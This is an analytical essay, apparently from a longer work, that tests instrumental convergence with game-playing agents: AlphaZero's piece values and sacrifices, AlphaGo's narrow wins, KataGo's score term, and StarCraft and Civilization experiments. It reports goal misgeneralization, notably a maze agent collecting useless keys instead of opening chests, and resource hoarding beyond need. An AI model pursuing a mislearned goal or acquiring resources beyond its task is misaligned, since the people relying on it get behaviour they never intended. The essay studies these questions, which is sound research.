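AlphaZero's earliest self-play games were close to random. According to *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), a book by two chess masters with access to AlphaZero's games, DeepMind stopped these games after a certain number of moves and called them draws. Occasionally one side won by chance, and those wins gave AlphaZero its first information about which positions were good. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Chess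 programs had already been stronger than any human for years, so AlphaZero was clearly superhuman.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes Stockfish's evaluation as a weighted sum of features that people designed, including point values for material. Stockfish protects its rooks partly because its programmers gave rooks a high score, while any value AlphaZero places on a rook has to come from the rook's connection with winning.

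### How AlphaZero came to value material

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined AlphaZero's network at many stages of a million-step training run to find out what it learns and when. They began with concepts that programmers had already turned into formulas, such as Stockfish's scores for material, king safety and mobility (how freely a player's pieces can move). They fed the network positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 layers produces. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of a few of those numbers that matched the concept's score, then tested it on positions they had set aside. A good match means that the layer holds the information in a form that is easy to extract.

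This method, known as probing, shows what information a network contains, but not whether the network uses it. Surprisingly, in well-trained networks, the probes for the material balance worked best on an early layer and much worse on later ones. McGrath and colleagues think the network probably calculates the balance early, uses it in further calculations, and then discards it or stores it in a more complicated form. This is consistent with a program that treats material as one input to its estimate of the result.

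A second analysis dealt with the value v directly. The researchers tried to predict it from piece counts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ + b)

Each d is the difference between the two players' counts of one kind of piece, each w is that piece's weight, b is a constant, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the conventional piece values.

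The researchers then repeated the analysis with six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material began to predict AlphaZero's value after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to help predict it from about 32,000. Space, roughly the safe room a player has behind their own pawns, gained a little weight late in training. Material probably came first because an extra queen helps even a player who moves almost at random, whereas mobility helps only a player who can use it.

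Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, noticed a similar sequence in games between successive versions before he had seen the other results. The version from step 16,000 misjudged complicated exchanges and lost material to the version from step 32,000. The 64,000 version gave up material for attacks on the king, which the 32,000 version tended to underestimate. Some of these sacrifices failed against the 128,000 version, which took the material, defended well and won with the extra pieces. AlphaZero learned to gather material before it learned when to give it up. Whether a sacrifice was a good idea also depended on the defender, just as the value of fetching a third coin in Raid depends on how often Blue attacks.

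Both analyses measure correlations, and a player with an extra rook often has other advantages. A more direct test would be to remove a rook from thousands of positions and record how much v falls.

### Piece values under other rules

If AlphaZero values pieces because they help it win, then changing what the pieces can do should change their values. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained the program from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants. For each set of rules, they fitted a tanh formula like the one above to the results of 10,000 fast games AlphaZero played against itself, rather than to the network's value. The table shows some of the resulting piece values in pawns.

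| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

AlphaZero's piece values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional ones, but in a variant where pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns. Tomašev and colleagues saw AlphaZero frequently trade a knight or bishop for about two pawns there, so its play changed along with the piece values.

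Because the values are measured in pawns, the lower values in the sideways variant mean that either the pieces became less useful or the pawns became more useful. The second is more likely, because the new rule gives extra moves only to pawns. Each piece is worth 1.6 to 1.9 times as many pawns in ordinary chess as in the sideways variant, which is consistent with the pieces keeping their value and pawns becoming 1.6 to 1.9 times as useful.

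The shift is good evidence that training fits a piece's value to its usefulness. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the goal changes, because in eight of the nine variants the goal is still checkmate. In the ninth, a player can also win by forcing stalemate, which is normally a draw. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but their king isn't under attack. A rook is worth 4.76 pawns in this variant instead of 5.63, perhaps because a single extra pawn wins more often when the weaker side can't escape with a draw. But the rook's value also drops to 5.02 when the rules only forbid castling, so the change of goal may explain little of the drop.

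Another drawback of these values is that they come from game results, and a player who is already winning tends to capture more pieces. The researchers also trained a new network for each variant. Similarly, *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The training process adapts to new rules, but a network already trained on standard chess would presumably still undervalue pawns if they could move sideways.

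### When another queen doesn't matter

The tanh formula also shows why extra material matters less to a player who is far ahead. If a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is (1 + v)/2. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra pawn adds 0.2 to the sum inside the tanh and that a queen is worth 9.5 pawns.

| Current lead | Expected score | Expected score with one more pawn |
|---|---|---|
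| None | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| One queen | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Two queens | 99.95% | 99.97% |

A pawn is worth almost ten percentage points when the players are equal, less than one when its owner is already a queen ahead, and almost nothing when its owner is two queens ahead.

Self-capture chess, one of the variants, lets players capture their own pieces, so it happened to test what AlphaZero does with such a surplus. Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero captured its own pieces in 52.5% of 10,000 games. In 86.9% of these captures it removed a pawn, which can open a path for an attack. In about 1%, or at least 50 captures, it removed its queen. Most of the queen captures were unnecessary and came when AlphaZero was already winning. The researchers explain that it had no incentive to win quickly, since they had trained it without discounting later wins.

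AlphaZero gave away its queen for nothing when it was going to win with or without the queen. A program that had come to value material for its own sake would have kept it. This is an unusually clear example of how a game-playing program treats a resource it no longer needs.

### A rook for a trapped queen

When a game is still undecided, AlphaZero gives up material to get something in return. A good example is a 2017 game against Stockfish that Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks". AlphaZero, playing White, had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and four pawns after Black's 45th move. Stockfish had a queen, two rooks, a knight and six pawns, so AlphaZero was two pawns behind. Stockfish's queen had just retreated to h8, the corner square beside its own king. (Letters give a square's column, from a on White's left to h on the right, and numbers give its row, counted from White's side.)

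| Moves | What happened |
|---|---|
| 46. Qb4 Nc5 | White's queen attacks the rook on e7, and Black's knight blocks the attack. |
| 47. Rxc5 bxc5 | White's rook takes the knight, and a pawn takes the rook. |
| 48. Qh4 Rde8 | White's queen attacks the same rook from the other side, and Black defends it. |
| 49. Rf6 Rf8 | White's last rook blocks the diagonal that was the black queen's way out. |
| 50. Qf4 | White's queen moves closer and keeps guarding the rook on f6. |

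Black's queen could now move only to squares where White would capture it, and Black's king, beside it, couldn't move. By the traditional count, AlphaZero had increased its deficit from two pawns to four, but if the trapped queen counts as zero, AlphaZero was five pawns ahead.

AlphaZero had time to advance a pawn to g5, which guarded the rook and so freed its queen to cross the board and take a pawn. Stockfish then gave up its queen for the rook. That left AlphaZero with a queen, a bishop and four pawns against two rooks and four pawns, and it won four moves later.

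In another game, "Endgame class", AlphaZero gave up material for space. Playing Black, it let a knight take one of its most advanced pawns while it pushed pawns forward on the other side of the board until they hemmed in White's king. The king never got out, and AlphaZero won when White could not stop another black pawn from reaching the far end of the board.

### How the engines judged these positions

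Sadler also analyzed "Risky rooks" with conventional chess engines. Even after six hours or more, they chose to retreat the queen into the corner, although this may have been just the least bad move in a difficult position.

Conventional engines of that period could easily underrate the importance of a piece being trapped because they added up separate scores for material, mobility and other features. In a sample position from Sadler and Regan, Stockfish's middlegame score for White includes 8,599 points for material, 147 for mobility and 40 for space. With scores like these, mobility can rarely make up for a lost rook unless the search finds a way to win something back. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that traditional engines apply concepts such as mobility with little selectivity, so they have to give these concepts low weights. A neural network can learn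 to give mobility a lot of weight in positions where it matters.

AlphaZero's own estimates are available for one position from "Exactly how to attack", a game from the later match. AlphaZero, playing White, was two pawns behind on move 30 but went on to win. After searching only 64 positions on that move, it estimated its expected score at 65.7% (a v of about 0.31). This figure is an average over the moves it had examined, with more weight on those it had examined most, whereas Stockfish rates a position by the best line it has found. The pawn move AlphaZero eventually played already had an expected score of 87.1%.

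### How often AlphaZero sacrifices

Experts picked these games because they are striking, so we can't tell from them how often AlphaZero sacrifices material. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports that Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices in "Exactly how to attack", but that game was one of Sadler's favorites. Silver and colleagues published 20 of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish with their 2018 paper. They write that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage in several games, which is too vague for calculating a rate.

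The self-capture games are a much better sample, because the researchers counted the captures in all 10,000 of them. AlphaZero also played both sides, so the sacrifices can't have depended on a weakness in Stockfish. However, that variant has ways to give up material that don't exist in ordinary chess, and some of the captures were pointless.

DeepMind published 110 games from AlphaZero's main match with Stockfish, and Sadler selected ten of them as favorites. Someone could go through the other 100 and count how often each program gave up material without winning it back within a few moves. If AlphaZero did so much more often than Stockfish, the famous games would fairly represent its style.

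### Trading material for control

A player can also give up material to gain information. In the board game Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces until the pieces meet in an attack, so losing a weak piece can be worthwhile if it exposes a strong one. DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned Stratego by self-play and reached expert level in 2022, makes such trades. It can estimate a high chance of winning even with fewer strong pieces than its opponent, if it has located the opponent's best pieces and kept its own hidden.

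AlphaZero's sacrifices show that it treats material as a means to an end, but they don't show that it is indifferent to control. It gave up a rook to lock in a queen, and a pawn to gain space and confine a king. Sadler and Regan describe it as skilled at increasing its own pieces' mobility and restricting its opponent's. A defender of instrumental convergence could therefore argue that AlphaZero was exchanging a weaker form of power for a stronger one.

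This argument is reasonable as long as "control" is defined independently of who wins. If every successful sacrifice counts as a gain in control, no chess game could be evidence against the argument. Mobility has such an independent definition, and McGrath and colleagues found that it helped predict AlphaZero's value even with material in the same formula. Space, the closest thing in chess to territory, added much less.

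Even restricting the opponent's moves helps only up to a point. A player who takes away all of the opponent's legal moves wins if the opponent's king is under attack, but otherwise the game is a draw by stalemate. A program that always preferred to restrict its opponent further would draw games it had nearly won, so the last bit of control can do harm, like Red's fifth coin. In the variant where stalemate counts as a win, 37.2% of AlphaZero's decisive games ended in stalemate, often when checkmate was also possible. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, which it could hardly have done without learning to avoid stalemating a losing opponent.

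## Go: territory beyond what is needed to win

In Go, the player with more territory wins, whereas material in chess doesn't count toward the result. Gathering territory is therefore part of playing to win, as gathering coins is in the version of Raid where the player with more coins wins. But any lead in territory is enough, and programs rewarded only for winning often win by a very small margin.

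### Scoring and komi

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid with 361 intersections. The stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The player with the higher total wins, and the margin of victory doesn't matter.

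If every intersection ends up belonging to Black or White, White needs 177 of the 361 to win. A win-only reward is the same whether White finishes with 177 or 227. CICERO's reward instead used sum-of-squares scoring, so each extra center raised its score even when it was already ahead.

### A safe move and a greedy move

Suppose a program is choosing between two moves. The safe move wins by 1.5 points with probability 0.99, and the greedy move wins by 20.5 points with probability 0.95. If the program loses after either move, it loses by 10.5 points.

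| Average outcome | Safe move | Greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Winning margin in points | 1.38 | 18.95 |

An agent rewarded only for the result plays the safe move, while one rewarded for its margin plays the greedy move. The second agent would still play the greedy move if losses were heavier. If both moves lose by the same amount, that amount would have to be about 450 points before the safe move had the better average margin, which is impossible on a board with 361 intersections.

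How much an extra point helps the first agent depends on how settled the game is. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe a Go program that estimates its chance of winning as

1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

The lead is the program's predicted margin, including komi, and β is larger when the prediction is more certain. The table shows how much one more point of territory raises the chance of winning, in percentage points. β is 0.1 for an unsettled game and 10 for one that is almost over.

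| Lead before the extra point | Unsettled game | Almost over |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 98.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 20.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

While the game is unsettled, more territory helps even a player who is 20 points ahead. Near the end, the point that turns a narrow loss into a narrow win raises the chance of winning from almost zero to almost certain, and any points beyond it add practically nothing.

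### AlphaGo's late moves

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the predecessor to AlphaZero, won 4–1 in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. An improved version won 3–0 in May 2017 against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. According to Google's blog post *AlphaGo*, published before the first match, the program first learned to predict 30 million moves by human experts and then improved through self-play. Its value function predicted who would win but not by how much.

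Chouard, an editor at *Nature* who reported from the 2016 match, wrote that AlphaGo sometimes played moves that lost material because it was maximizing its chance of winning, while human players tend to maximize territory. Andy Jackson of the American Go Association thought some of these odd moves may have led Lee to underestimate the program early in the first game.

In the second game, commentators thought AlphaGo's 167th move was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back. The professional An Younggil suggested that such a slack move might be better understood as a "declaration of victory". The British Go Association reported that AlphaGo was only a few points ahead when Lee resigned.

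The professional Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015, wrote about the match for DeepMind with access to the program's estimates. His *Challenge Match* describes a moment in the fifth game when AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 84%. Lee moved toward the center, where AlphaGo had a large area, but AlphaGo did not try to protect it. It played some exchanges elsewhere and then a solid, cautious move, and its estimate rose to 86%. Fan remarks that AlphaGo "never gets too attached to its own territory".

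Earlier in that game, AlphaGo had let a group of its stones die when it could have made serious trouble for Lee. Fan found that AlphaGo's estimate had barely changed, and thought AlphaGo might have been giving up the stones for a gain at the bottom of the board. But Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early in the game. The steady estimate doesn't show whether losing the group was a mistake, because a program's estimate also stays steady when it overlooks a better move.

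Every game against Lee ended in a resignation, so nobody counted the final margin. The first game against Ke did go to a count, and AlphaGo won by half a point, which Hassabis called "the closest margin possible," as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. AlphaGo was playing White and had 7.5 points of komi, so it must have won with seven points less territory on the board than Ke.

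According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), Hassabis explained afterward that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning and takes what it estimates to be "the most certain path to victory". On this account, AlphaGo gives up points to make winning more likely.

Morandin and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation. When the chance of winning is very high or very low, it hardly differs between a good move and a poor one, so the program can't tell them apart. AlphaGo may then lose points without gaining anything in return. Both explanations are probably right for different moves. Researchers could test which one fits a given move by using a score-predicting program to find where AlphaGo lost points, then checking whether the move also made the result more certain.

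AlphaGo probably didn't learn this habit from human games if, as Chouard says, people tend to maximize territory. In an earlier paper, also titled *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues describe the same limitation in AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, which learned without human games. They write that such programs play suboptimal moves when ahead and often win by small margins.

AlphaGo also gave up territory long before the end of a game. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) shows a game in which AlphaGo's opponent holds three corners and AlphaGo has little secure territory, but its stones have influence across the whole board. Influence is the effect of stones on the area around them, and it can become territory later. One could see this as trading some control for more, as with AlphaZero's chess sacrifices. In another game, though, AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second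 line from the edge, which gained four points of territory but gave its opponent strength and influence. It did this to keep the opponent's stones separated, and went on to gain a winning advantage. AlphaGo didn't consistently prefer territory or influence, which makes sense if both were means to winning.

### Why KataGo has a score term

These habits make a program less useful to people who want to learn from it. A player reviewing a game wants to know the best move even after the result is clear. These programs also play badly in handicap games when they give a weaker player a head start. If their chance of winning is close to zero, they rate all their moves about equally, so they have little basis for choosing between them.

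*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, a superhuman program that learned from self-play without human games. Wu gave it an incentive to improve its score for the sake of game analysis and handicap play. Morandin and colleagues explain that the simplest way to do this, replacing the reward for winning with the final margin, leads to weaker play. With that reward, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

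KataGo instead maximizes the sum of two terms. The first is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin KataGo predicts at the start of each search, and b is the width of the board, normally 19. The constant c sets how much the score matters. Wu started with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points and c is 0.4. Winning by 11 instead adds 0.013, and winning by 29 adds 0.2. The arctangent levels off, so no margin can add more than 0.4. Changing a loss into a win adds 2 through the first term, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. KataGo should therefore give up about 0.7 percentage points of its chance of winning to gain one point of territory, and 10 percentage points to gain 19. It should never give up more than 20 percentage points,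 however much territory it would gain.

This is enough to change the choice in the earlier example. If KataGo predicts a 1.5-point win, the safe move is worth 0.98 and the greedy move 1.08, so it plays the greedy one. It would switch to the safe move if the greedy move won only 90% of the time.

Because x₀ changes with the predicted score, KataGo's incentive to gain territory doesn't fade as its lead grows. If x₀ stayed at zero, the next point would be worth less than a fifth as much at a 40-point lead as at an even score. With x₀ at 40, it is again worth 0.013.

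The formula implies that KataGo should keep playing for points in games it has already won or lost. Wu reports that this kept such positions useful for training, but doesn't compare KataGo's style with that of a version without the score term. Wu did test a version that did not learn to predict either the score or the owner of each intersection, and it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. That mainly shows the benefit of predicting territory, which can help a program win even if it has no incentive to take more than it needs.

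SAI provides better evidence about playing style. Its network learns only from wins and losses, but in games with many different values of komi, so it can estimate its chance of winning with any number of bonus points. When SAI is ahead, it can evaluate positions as if its opponent had extra points, so that gaining more points noticeably raises its estimated chance of winning. At the most extreme setting, SAI always evaluates the game as even, and Morandin and colleagues describe the result as a "greedy score-maximizing agent". They found that moderate settings led to higher scores on a 9-by-9 board, and that SAI played fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero. The same network can play for a bare win or for a large margin without retraining.

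### Certainty and the end of the game

Even in a game decided by territory, an agent rewarded only for the result need not take as much territory as it can. But it has reason to take any territory that makes winning more certain. In the unsettled game in the table, even extending a lead from 20 points to 21 makes a win more certain.

Extra territory can also protect against mistakes in the program's own estimates. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, an online discussion among Go players, one participant suggested that a larger margin might be worth a tiny loss in estimated winning chance, as a buffer against blind spots. AlphaGo had such a blind spot in its one loss to Lee, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70% just after Lee's decisive 78th move. The estimate fell only several moves later. An agent that allowed for such errors might keep collecting points as a precaution,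 much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps rechecking its count. AlphaGo apparently learned little of this caution, perhaps because its opponents in self-play had the same blind spots and rarely made it lose a narrow lead.

Making a win more certain doesn't always mean taking more territory, though. In the example, the safe move gives up 19 points to raise the chance of winning by four percentage points. An observer who expected the agent to take more territory whenever it could would predict the wrong move.

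A more serious difficulty is that a game of Go ends, and any extra territory is then worthless. As Chouard points out, the rules of Go define what a winning position is, whereas people who give AI systems real-world tasks have to define it themselves. If a task has no end, there may be no point at which the agent has enough resources.

Suppose we change the example so that the program plays two games against an equal opponent and gets a reward of 1 for each win. If it wins the first game, it carries its margin into the second as bonus points, and if it loses, the second game starts even. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 1.5 points gives it a 54% chance of winning the second game, and a bonus of 20.5 points gives it an 89% chance. The safe move now leads to an average of 1.53 wins and the greedy move to 1.82, so the program should play the greedy move even though the reward for each win still doesn't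 depend on the margin.

In the second game, it should go back to playing safe, because there is no later game where it could use the extra points. If the series never ended, it would always have some reason to build a larger lead, although each additional point would eventually help less than the one before.

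## Same game, different goal: does the acquisition persist?

Nearly all the programs so far played to win, or for a score close to it. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals, so agents that share a single goal can't test it, however well they play. A better test is to keep the game fixed, change the goal, and count what the agents gather. If agents with very different goals all build workers and bases, a reward for winning can't explain the building. Games would support the claim much less if the building stopped whenever the goal changed.

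Raid shows how such a test works and how it can mislead. Suppose Red faces the timid Blue, and we give Red one of four goals.

| Red's goal | Best play | Coins gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Gather until an attack is certain to succeed, then attack | 3 or more |
| Lose | Attack at once | 0 |
| End the game quickly | Attack at once | 0 |
| Make the game last | Never attack | No limit |

Half of these goals lead Red to gather coins, but that proportion depends entirely on which goals we list. Tarsney avoids the problem by imagining goals drawn at random, while researchers who train real agents have to pick a few.

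The Red whose goal is a long game ends up with the most coins, though it has no use for them. It gathers because the rules allow only two moves and the other one ends the game. If players could also pass, this Red would have no reason to prefer gathering. A fair test therefore needs goals that don't include the resource and moves that let an agent pursue those goals without gathering it. It also needs skilled agents, since a beginner may fail to gather only because it hasn't learned how.

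### Winning or score in StarCraft II

DeepMind and Blizzard ran something close to this test two years before AlphaStar, in *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained agents to play Terran on one map against the easiest built-in opponent, rewarding some only for winning and others for the change in the game's built-in score.

That score adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises it and losing units lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged, because a worker bought for 50 minerals also counts for 50. An agent that maximized the score should therefore build a large economy. At the mining rates given earlier, an extra worker with a mineral patch to itself brings in about 420 minerals in ten minutes.

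Most of the agents rewarded for the score left their first workers to mine and built nothing else. The agents rewarded for the result never found a workable strategy either. The best of them used a Terran ability to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of the enemy's reach. The easy opponent then struggled to destroy them within the 30-minute limit, and the game ended in a tie.

So the agents with the most direct reason to build an economy didn't build one, and the most successful agent with a win-only reward gave up its ground. But these agents were very weak. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and trained every agent for 600 million steps, and none learned to win a single game. AlphaStar later built a large economy with the same reward for winning, although it had human games to learn from. The 2017 results therefore provide very little evidence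 about which goals call for an economy. They do show that an agent won't gather even a useful resource unless it has learned to do so.

The training method may have made this hard to learn. It updated the network after every 40 actions, or about 14 seconds of play, and relied on the value function to estimate later rewards. A worker takes almost that long to build, so nearly all of its income came after the cutoff. The comparison also changed the timing of rewards along with the goal, because agents trained on the score were rewarded throughout the game, while those trained on the result were rewarded only at the end.

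The same researchers built several mini-games, two of which are more useful to compare. In both, the agent starts with a small base and has a fixed amount of time. One rewards it for the minerals and gas it collects, and the other for the marines (basic Terran soldiers) it trains. A good player has to build more workers in both games, even though minerals are the goal in the first and only a means in the second.

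| Player | Resources collected | Marines trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | Under 1 |
| Best untrained random network | 2,318 | 8 |
| Best trained agent | 3,978 | 6 |
| DeepMind game tester | 6,880 | 138 |
| Grandmaster player | 7,566 | 133 |

Only the best agent in the resource game learned to raise its income by building workers, and it still collected about half as much as the Grandmaster. In the marine game, training did no better than trying random networks. Comparing the two games is a good way to test for convergence, but so far only the two people have played both well enough for the comparison to be informative. A repeat with stronger agents should also allow the same actions in both games, because the researchers restricted them in the marine game.

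*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes somewhat stronger agents. Agents rewarded for winning did well against the weaker built-in opponents. An agent rewarded for the built-in score sometimes kept raising it and passed up its best chance to attack, like Red gathering coins in front of the timid Blue. Changing the reward changed what the agents did with an advantage. But the score counts possessions directly, so this is the familiar effect of a shaped reward, and it doesn't show whether agents with unrelated goals would gather resources too.

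### Several ways to win in Civilization

Civilization is a series of strategy games in which players found cities, research technologies, and trade or fight with their rivals over hundreds of turns. It suits this test better than StarCraft because a player can win on the same map in quite different ways. In Civilization V, these include conquering the rivals' original capitals, launching a spaceship, spreading one's culture, and winning election as world leader. Territory is part of the goal only for conquest, and is at most a means to the other victories.

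Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vox Deorum*, had two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, play 1,408 full games of a modified Civilization V and compared them with 919 games played by the built-in AI alone. Each turn, the model chose which victory to aim for and set broad economic and military priorities, then the built-in AI moved the units and ran the cities. Both models won about as often as the built-in AI did by itself. The built-in AI is a modest standard, since computer players in these games often need large bonuses to keep up with people.

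Compared with the built-in AI, GPT-OSS-120B spent 44 percentage points more of its time aiming for conquest and less time aiming for every other kind of victory. GLM-4.6 spent 12 points more on conquest and 16 points more on culture.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many cities the models had under each goal, and such a count would be hard to interpret because the models chose their own goals. For example, a model might turn to conquest whenever it already has a lot of land. It would then have more cities in its conquest games than in its culture games, even if its goal never affected how much it expanded.

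One published turn does show expansion in pursuit of a peaceful goal. On turn 12 of a game as Poland, the model is aiming for a cultural victory and has also selected "EarlyExpansion", a priority that favors building settlers to found new cities. It plans to research mining partly because mines will help produce those settlers. The convergence thesis predicts this behavior, but this is one turn of one game. The list of options also recommended early expansion whenever good land was available, whatever victory the player was pursuing.

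The system could support a much better experiment with few changes. Researchers could assign the victory type at random, keep it fixed for the whole game, and let the model choose its economic priorities. They could then compare how often it chooses early expansion under each goal. Those choices would be more informative than city counts, which also reflect the built-in AI's own tendencies in founding cities.

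In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) gave language models full control of Civilization VI, the next game in the series. The models won 3 of 23 games, all by science victory. By turn 100, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 averaged 4.67 cities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4. However, every model received the same written advice, which recommended having four or five cities by that turn and described a settler as the best choice for a player who was behind. The city counts may reflect little more than the models following this advice.

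Andrews and colleagues also ran four games in which only a military victory was possible, and the models lost all four. These games used a different map and a higher difficulty, so even a large difference in the number of cities couldn't be attributed to the goal. A low city count also doesn't always reflect what a model planned. The models carried out only about half to two-thirds of their stated plans within ten turns, and "Found second city" was among the plans they failed to carry out in time.

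Another drawback of language models here is that they come with a great deal of knowledge about human history, politics and war, as *CivRealm* (2024) notes about its own agents, which play an open-source relative of Civilization. A model that founds cities on the way to a cultural victory may be following strategy guides, much as an imitation agent follows recorded games.

Agents trained from scratch would avoid this problem. *Terra Nova* (McInroe, 2025) presents a training environment modeled on Civilization V, with six players and four ways to win. Its standard reward would invalidate the test because it rewards agents for things like growing cities. McInroe points out that an agent could earn a lot of this reward without meeting any victory condition. But researchers can replace it with a reward for winning, and could limit that reward to one kind of victory at a time.

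The types of victory have different requirements. A scientific victory takes a series of technologies, the parts of a spaceship, and an aluminum mine. A diplomatic victory takes 12 votes, which a player can get from certain buildings, policies and friendly city-states. McInroe doesn't report results for any trained agents. If agents trained separately for science, culture and diplomacy all founded many more cities than their victories required, that would be evidence of convergence, but only across a narrow range of goals, since each agent would be trying to beat five rivals.

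### Keys without chests

Researchers can also keep the goal fixed and change whether a resource is useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) does this with a simple maze game containing keys and locked chests. An agent picks up a key by walking over it, and each chest it opens uses up one key. It earns reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys.

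With k keys and c chests, the agent can open at most min(k, c) chests, so an extra key helps only if there are fewer keys than chests. During training, there were always twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were unnecessary.

The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying, and spent the rest of the game on this while chests remained unopened.

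Collecting the spare keys also reduced the agent's discounted reward. Training used a γ of 0.999, so a 50-step detour before the last chest lowers that chest's discounted value by about 5%. An agent that treated keys only as a means of opening chests would have skipped the detour.

In the training mazes, an agent whose goal was to collect keys, and which opened chests along the way, would have behaved almost exactly like one whose goal was only to open chests. The difference shows only where keys are plentiful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned reward. But their description of its goal is a summary of its behavior, and a simpler habit, such as heading for any key in sight, might look much the same.

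Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training can leave such a habit in place. Suppose the maximum score in any maze is 1, and a fraction α of the training mazes penalize collecting useless keys. The habit then lowers an agent's average score by at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, the habit can survive whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if 1% of the mazes penalize the habit, training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may never remove it.

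One remedy is to train more often on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this made agents in maze-like games less likely to learn the wrong goal, although it didn't always work. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always lay during training, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

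This may explain why AlphaZero threw away queens it no longer needed, while the maze agent kept collecting keys. AlphaZero had trained under the same rules and had presumably played many games in which it was far ahead, so it could learn that a spare queen made no difference, whereas the maze agent had never seen a spare key.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to gather a resource because it is useful, then keep gathering it when it isn't. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict this, because a resource that no longer helps has no instrumental value. The result is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Continued gathering in a new situation is poor evidence that an agent has worked out what would serve its goal, but an agent could also gather more than its goal gives it reason to.

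### Tests for a superhuman agent

Nobody seems to have repeated the keys-and-chests test with AlphaStar, OpenAI Five or any superhuman program. In StarCraft, researchers could give both players more minerals at the start than they could spend. A player would still need a few workers to put up buildings, but no miners. If a trained agent kept sending new workers to mine while fighting as well as ever, it would resemble the maze agent. If it played badly overall, the test would show only that the situation was too unfamiliar.

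Researchers could then resume training with the new starting minerals and a win-only reward. Mining should gradually disappear if it was only a means to winning, although the KL penalty could preserve it in an agent like AlphaStar.

Dota 2 allows a more precise test, because a script bought most of OpenAI Five's items. If the script were switched off and the agents couldn't shop for themselves, gold would be nearly useless. After more training, agents rewarded only for winning should still stay near the creeps for experience but stop competing for the last hits that earn gold. Agents trained with OpenAI's shaped reward would have reason to keep competing, because they would still be rewarded for gold.

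No one appears to have trained a superhuman agent for several different goals in one game and counted a resource that none of the goals includes. The score-maximizing version of SAI has a different goal from an ordinary Go program, but that goal is territory itself. The chess variant in which stalemate counts as a win changes the goal only slightly. No StarCraft agent at AlphaStar's level has had to play for survival or for a quick defeat, and no one has assigned a superhuman Civilization agent a type of victory and counted its cities.

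Generals.io may be the quickest game to test this in, since the superhuman 2026 agent needed only a week of training. Researchers could train one copy to capture the enemy general, another to keep its own general safe for 500 turns, and a third to lose as quickly as possible. They could then compare how much land each copy held at the same turn.

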